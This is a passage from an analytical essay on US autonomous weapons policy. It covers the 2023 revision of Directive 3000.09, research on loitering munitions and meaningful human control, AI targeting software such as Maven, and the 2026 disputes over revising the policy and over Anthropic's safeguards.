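| Request for an urgent waiver | The three officials together | Any one of the approving officials |
| AI | No separate rules | Must follow the Pentagon's AI principles |

The 2023 directive kept the clause on "appropriate levels of human judgment", changing only "shall" to "will". Scharre thinks changing the phrase itself would have been very significant, because it had become central to the American position at the UN.

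*Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* lists the removal of the word "human" before "operator" among the directive's main novelties, and notes that the United States and five allies put the new definition into draft articles they submitted in Geneva the same year. The removal probably makes no legal difference, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledges. The Department of Defense had used nearly the same definition of an operator in 2012. However, the edit also replaced "human control" with "operator control" in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

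Much of the new material is about procedure. Scharre explains that under the old directive, it was unclear how to start a review or whom to ask whether a weapon needed one, and nothing in the procurement process required anyone to ask. Under the 2023 version, requests go to the Under Secretary for Policy, and officials must document any decision that a weapon is exempt. The directive also adds a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that lead to a review or an exemption. A new working group of officials from the policy, procurement, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff gives advice but does not make the final decision.

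Several provisions are stricter. A weapon that has passed review needs another review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change substantially. Before development, reviewers must check that the design and planned use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Technology and data must also be explainable to "relevant personnel". This comes close to the AutoNorms condition that operators understand how a system picks its targets, but the relevant personnel could be engineers rather than operators.

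Scharre considers the new definition of "specific target group" the most important clarification. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack such a group if an operator has selected it, and the glossary now explains that the term means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a model of tank. A weapon that searches for any tank of a certain type is therefore autonomous, even if a person chose the type. The glossary also redefines target selection, formerly the "determination" that forces would engage a target, as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which sounds less like a decision.

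Other changes relax the rules. The exemption for supervised air defence used to cover weapons placed with the people they protected, but now extends to weapons elsewhere on a network. A further exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. As Scharre notes, people no longer need to be close enough to shut the weapon down by hand, and the exemption for uncrewed vehicles omits the older exemption's restriction to sudden or massed attacks. The waiver clause no longer says that legal review cannot be waived, but another clause still requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

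Under the 2023 directive, a weapon with an autonomous mode, such as Patriot, no longer qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption, even if its crew approves every launch. But a Patriot that defends a base against missiles can still avoid senior review through the air defence exemption, which the directive widened. Patriot is the kind of weapon that AutoNorms studied most closely.

AutoNorms members seem to have written little about the 2023 update. The 2023 article by Bode and colleagues discusses only the 2012 directive. Their criticism of the judgment clause also applies to the update, which uses the same wording. Others have raised the objections to the new text.

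### Judgment or control

Defenders of the directive complain that people keep misreading it. An essay on the update in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, says the mistaken belief that it bans certain weapons is widespread even inside the Pentagon. Another mistake is to think that it requires a human in the loop. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for defence against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point in the decision cycle. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, called him "simply wrong".

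A good reason to let context set the level of human judgment is that a single minimum could easily be too strict for a warship with seconds to stop a missile, or too lax for a drone that can circle over a city for an hour. A rule that required a human to approve every shot would be met even if the operator pressed the button by reflex. The directive's test is better: whether design, testing, training and command together let people make real decisions.

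But Pelini's mistake also counts against the directive. He worked in the field and still misread the policy more than eight years after the Pentagon issued it. If officers in his position do not know what the policy requires, its flexible standard may give them little guidance.

Human Rights Watch objects that the Pentagon missed a chance in 2023 to clarify the clause, and that the policy binds only the Department of Defense. A weapon operated by the CIA would fall outside it. The Pentagon can also change the policy without approval from Congress or other countries. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic therefore want national law and a treaty. In the meantime, they want transparent reviews and few waivers.

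"Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", and the two standards overlap in practice. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), identifies three kinds of control that delegates in Geneva widely discuss: limits on the weapon itself, limits on where forces use it, and human interaction with it during use. The 2018 US paper endorsed examples of the first two. The 2023 directive added an explicit limit on area but lets commanders and operators decide how large that area is.

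The disagreement is mostly about the third kind of control and who decides what is enough. Bode and Watts want international law to guarantee that an operator can understand, question and stop an attack, while the United States wants each government to judge what control a particular weapon needs. Bode and colleagues doubt that the Geneva talks can settle this and suggest negotiating elsewhere, through the UN General Assembly or a separate conference, as states did for landmines. They expect the major military powers to stay out of such a treaty but think it could still stigmatise the weapons.

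The American position would be easier to defend if it included examples of too little judgment. The 2018 paper gave one, an operator who approves strikes by reflex, but neither version of the directive turned that example into a rule. Reviewers must confirm that a weapon's interface and training allow appropriate judgment, but the directive does not require them to publish what they accepted as appropriate.

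## Loitering munitions, targeting software and US policy from 2023 to 2026

After the Pentagon reissued its directive in 2023, a reporter asked about the weapons that might need senior review. A spokesperson replied that the department could not discuss the process "with regard to any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore have to study the weapons to learn how much human judgment the United States treats as appropriate. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, May 2023) followed up the pair's work on air defence. It examined loitering munitions, which are expendable uncrewed aircraft that circle over an area, find a target, fly into it and explode.

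The study's catalogue covers 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired, including the American Switchblade 300, made by AeroVironment and used by US forces. Bode and Watts again relied on open sources, and they acknowledge in a summary for the Red Cross's law blog that much of the technical information comes from manufacturers. They add case studies of Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, wars in which American troops were not the main users of these munitions. They collaborated on the report with Article 36, the organisation that introduced "meaningful human control", and argue for a treaty, as they did in the air defence study.

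### Where the human decides

Loitering munitions differ in how much they do by themselves. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars, is the most independent of the well-known models. Its crew chooses an area and the radar signals to look for. The Harpy can then search for up to nine hours and dive on a matching radar without anyone's approval. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can return to circling. The same company's later Harop has a camera and a two-way data link, so its operator can redirect it in flight, inspect the target on video, approve the attack and call it off.

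The Switchblade works more like the Harop. A soldier launches it and watches its video feed. Steve Gitlin, AeroVironment's marketing chief, explained in 2020 that the operator only indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there and stays on the target. For the remaining steps, Bode and Watts describe a procedure that most makers advertise, in which the operator checks the target on the screen, authorises the strike and can still "wave off" the weapon if civilians appear.

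Because a person makes that decision, the directive treats such a weapon as semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review, provided it has no autonomous mode. A Switchblade would lose this exemption if new software let it pick its own targets, because the Department of Defense requires senior approval for autonomous weapons made by modifying non-autonomous ones.

Other cases are harder to classify. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The commander selected the formation, as the directive requires, but it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation.

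### What the report establishes about control

Bode and Watts argue that loitering munitions make it harder to foresee when, where and against whom an army will use force. The anti-personnel and anti-armour models in the catalogue can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. The person who launches one may not know what it will hit, and a street that was empty at launch may be full of people when it strikes.

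The usual defense of loitering munitions is that an overhead camera gives the operator time to look, which a mortar crew does not have. Bode and Watts respond that the location of the strike is still uncertain at launch. This is a good response for the Harpy, which can attack without anyone looking again, but a weaker one for the Switchblade, whose operator sees the target before approving the strike.

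Their evidence about targets is more worrying, because 14 of the 24 systems are designed for use against people and makers advertise 18 for populated areas. Software can recognise a radar by its signal, and civilians rarely own radars, but whether a person is a lawful target depends on what that person is doing. The law also protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering, and a sensor may not detect that they are. Human inspection helps only if the operator can concentrate. Advertisements show operators in calm surroundings, but a soldier who carries the weapon in a backpack will use it near the front, under stress, and may accept whatever target the system suggests. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that one operator can control ten of its Warmate munitions at once, which would leave even less time for each decision.

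Bode and Watts also write that automation "already appears" to have reduced the quality of human control. The public evidence is too limited to establish this for most of these weapons, because it mixes reports of what they have done with claims about what they could do.

| System | What is known or reported about its use | What its maker has said |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade (United States) | An operator approves the strike | The technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today" |
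| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | A UN panel suggested that it attacked autonomously in Libya in 2020 | First advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", later said an operator performs every mission |
| Harpy (Israel) | Built to attack radars without approval, but whether anyone has used it that way is unclear | Advertises a nine-hour endurance |

The Kargu-2 shows why sales material is poor evidence. Its maker, STM, promoted the weapon's autonomy while looking for buyers, then emphasised the operator's role once the weapon became controversial. Bode and Watts conclude that armies do not appear to use current loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, but that some models have a "latent" ability to operate that way, which an army might use under pressure. For the Switchblade, the evidence of this ability is a remark by AeroVironment's chief executive about what is technically possible. Tan knows of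 no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. An autonomous armed jet ski under development, called Whiplash, could eventually become such a weapon.

Bode and Watts want a binding treaty that would:

- keep a person in direct, real-time control of each targeting decision
- limit how long a weapon can operate and over how large an area
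- ban machine learning and other unpredictable AI from targeting
- keep loitering munitions that work as autonomous weapons out of populated areas
- ban weapons that select people as targets, and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature

They also ask states to publish more about how operators control these weapons and what training they receive.

Apart from the limits on time and area, these rules go much further than the directive. Bode and Watts would extend the rule on real-time control to other weapons with automated targeting, so a strict reading would also ban the Phalanx's automatic mode. The ban on machine learning could backfire if trained software proved better than older methods at telling a civilian lorry from a military one.

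### Software that recommends targets

Even when a soldier selects a target on a screen, software may have influenced the choice long before launch. A 2024 review by AutoNorms researchers Anna Nadibaidze, Bode and Qiaochu Zhang examines this problem in decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose targets or actions to people but do not fire. The concern that operators may be unable to question a computer's output arose earlier with air defence systems.

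The 2023 directive may not cover this software. Its scope clause excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and the Department of Defense relies on its dictionary of military terms to define "weapon system". The directive applies when the computer in a missile battery points out potential targets to its crew, but the Pentagon can argue that it does not apply when a program at headquarters does the same thing and an officer passes the result to a pilot.

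In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande note that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets, yet people still read the definition as meaning drones and missiles. Software that directs a fleet of drones could also meet the definition, so they propose that it cover such software explicitly. Tan asks the Pentagon to explain how the policy treats AI agents that suggest courses of action to commanders.

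A wider definition of autonomous weapons would still not cover a program that only recommends targets, because the program does not engage them. If the Pentagon instead treated such a program as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the program would not need senior review, since a person would still select the target. But the rules on realistic testing, training and readable displays would apply, and those rules are probably more useful for this kind of software than approval by three senior officials.

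### Maven and the school in Minab

The most important American example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the Pentagon uses for intelligence and targeting. According to CSIS, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a formal program of record in March 2026 and in effect the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS) repeats reports that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, helped organise 1,000 attacks on the first day. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

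A thousand strikes in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. This average does not measure how long anyone spent on a target, since many people work at once and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war. Judging the quality of human control would require knowing how many people checked the targets, how long they spent, and how often they rejected one, none of which is public.

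In the early days of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 120 children. NOTUS writes that the school was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials also blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The companies involved have said little to settle the matter. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026). A Defense Department official, speaking about AI in general, told NOTUS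 that responsibility for its lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

Even if all of these statements are true, the system could still have contributed to the deaths. Officials could say much the same of Aegis after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. Software that correctly displays an old label has not malfunctioned, but it can make a mistaken target look as reliable as a valid one.

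It is equally possible that the software made no difference. If an intelligence database still listed the school as a military site, planners with a paper list could have made the same mistake. Nobody outside the government knows whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether it showed the age of the data, or who received the warnings and what they did with them. The war began seven months after AutoNorms officially ended and is not one of the project's case studies. Its three conditions still suggest that an inquiry should establish whether the people who approved the strike understood where the recommendation came from, knew what was at the site, and could check the recommendation against another source.

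### The directive under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives several reasons for adopting AI quickly. It says that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed adoption, and that competitors are developing autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also says that AI can protect American troops and make strikes more precise, which would spare civilians. The order requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. This resembles the AutoNorms condition that an operator must be able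 to abort an attack. But the order never mentions human judgment over the use of force, and monitoring a system's results is a looser requirement than assessing each target.

There is also a practical case for more autonomy. Jamming is a risk, and a single strike by a small drone in Ukraine can require three to six people to carry out, according to CSIS. Bondar and Mande warn that the United States cannot wait because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. But earlier in the same paper, they write that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy from start to finish and that Russia has come closest. The weaker claim still gives the Pentagon a reason to experiment, but less reason to skip steps in testing.

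The Defense Department official described the existing rules inaccurately, as Colonel Pelini had, telling NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers, had explained in March that a person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. If the Pentagon wants the policy the official described, the update could adopt it, but that would rule out weapons the Navy has used for decades.

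Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June how the new version would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from attacking American troops, according to Gallego's office. The question is reasonable given the Patriot incidents of 2003. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, is less concerned about the new version because he expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to legislate the human role in decisions to use force.

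The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would partly do this. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the armed forces use AI to plan attacks, so the standard would apply to targeting software whether or not it counted as a weapon. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. NOTUS points out that the draft does not define this judgment, so the bill would write the directive's main weakness into law.

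### Anthropic and the Autonomous Warfare Command

In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts.

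The June order generalises the government's position by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or alter an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. An army has good reason not to want a supplier to switch off its software during a war. But a supplier's contract was also one of the few outside limits on how the Pentagon uses AI, and without such limits more depends on a directive that the department can rewrite by itself.

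Spending and organisation are changing faster than the written policy. The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 to buy and integrate drones. The group began with $225 million, and its 2027 budget request was about $54 billion. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).

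In a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Creating a combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones.

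AutoNorms would pay particular attention to a less conspicuous item in the memo, an instruction to the services to create career fields for robotics. A new command will have to decide how many drones one person supervises and how much time that person has to check a target, and its first decisions could become habits before anyone debates them. These habits could also support human control if the command trains operators to question the software and gives them time to do so.

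### The talks at the United Nations

In 2023 Bode and Watts saw growing support in Geneva for banning autonomous weapons that people cannot control and regulating the rest. That year the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty by 2026. Delegates were still discussing a draft text in 2025, and Tan attributes part of the delay to disagreement over how to define an autonomous weapon.

The United States enters these talks without a domestic ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the country may feel compelled to develop them if its competitors do. Bode and Huelss described this competitive pressure in 2018.
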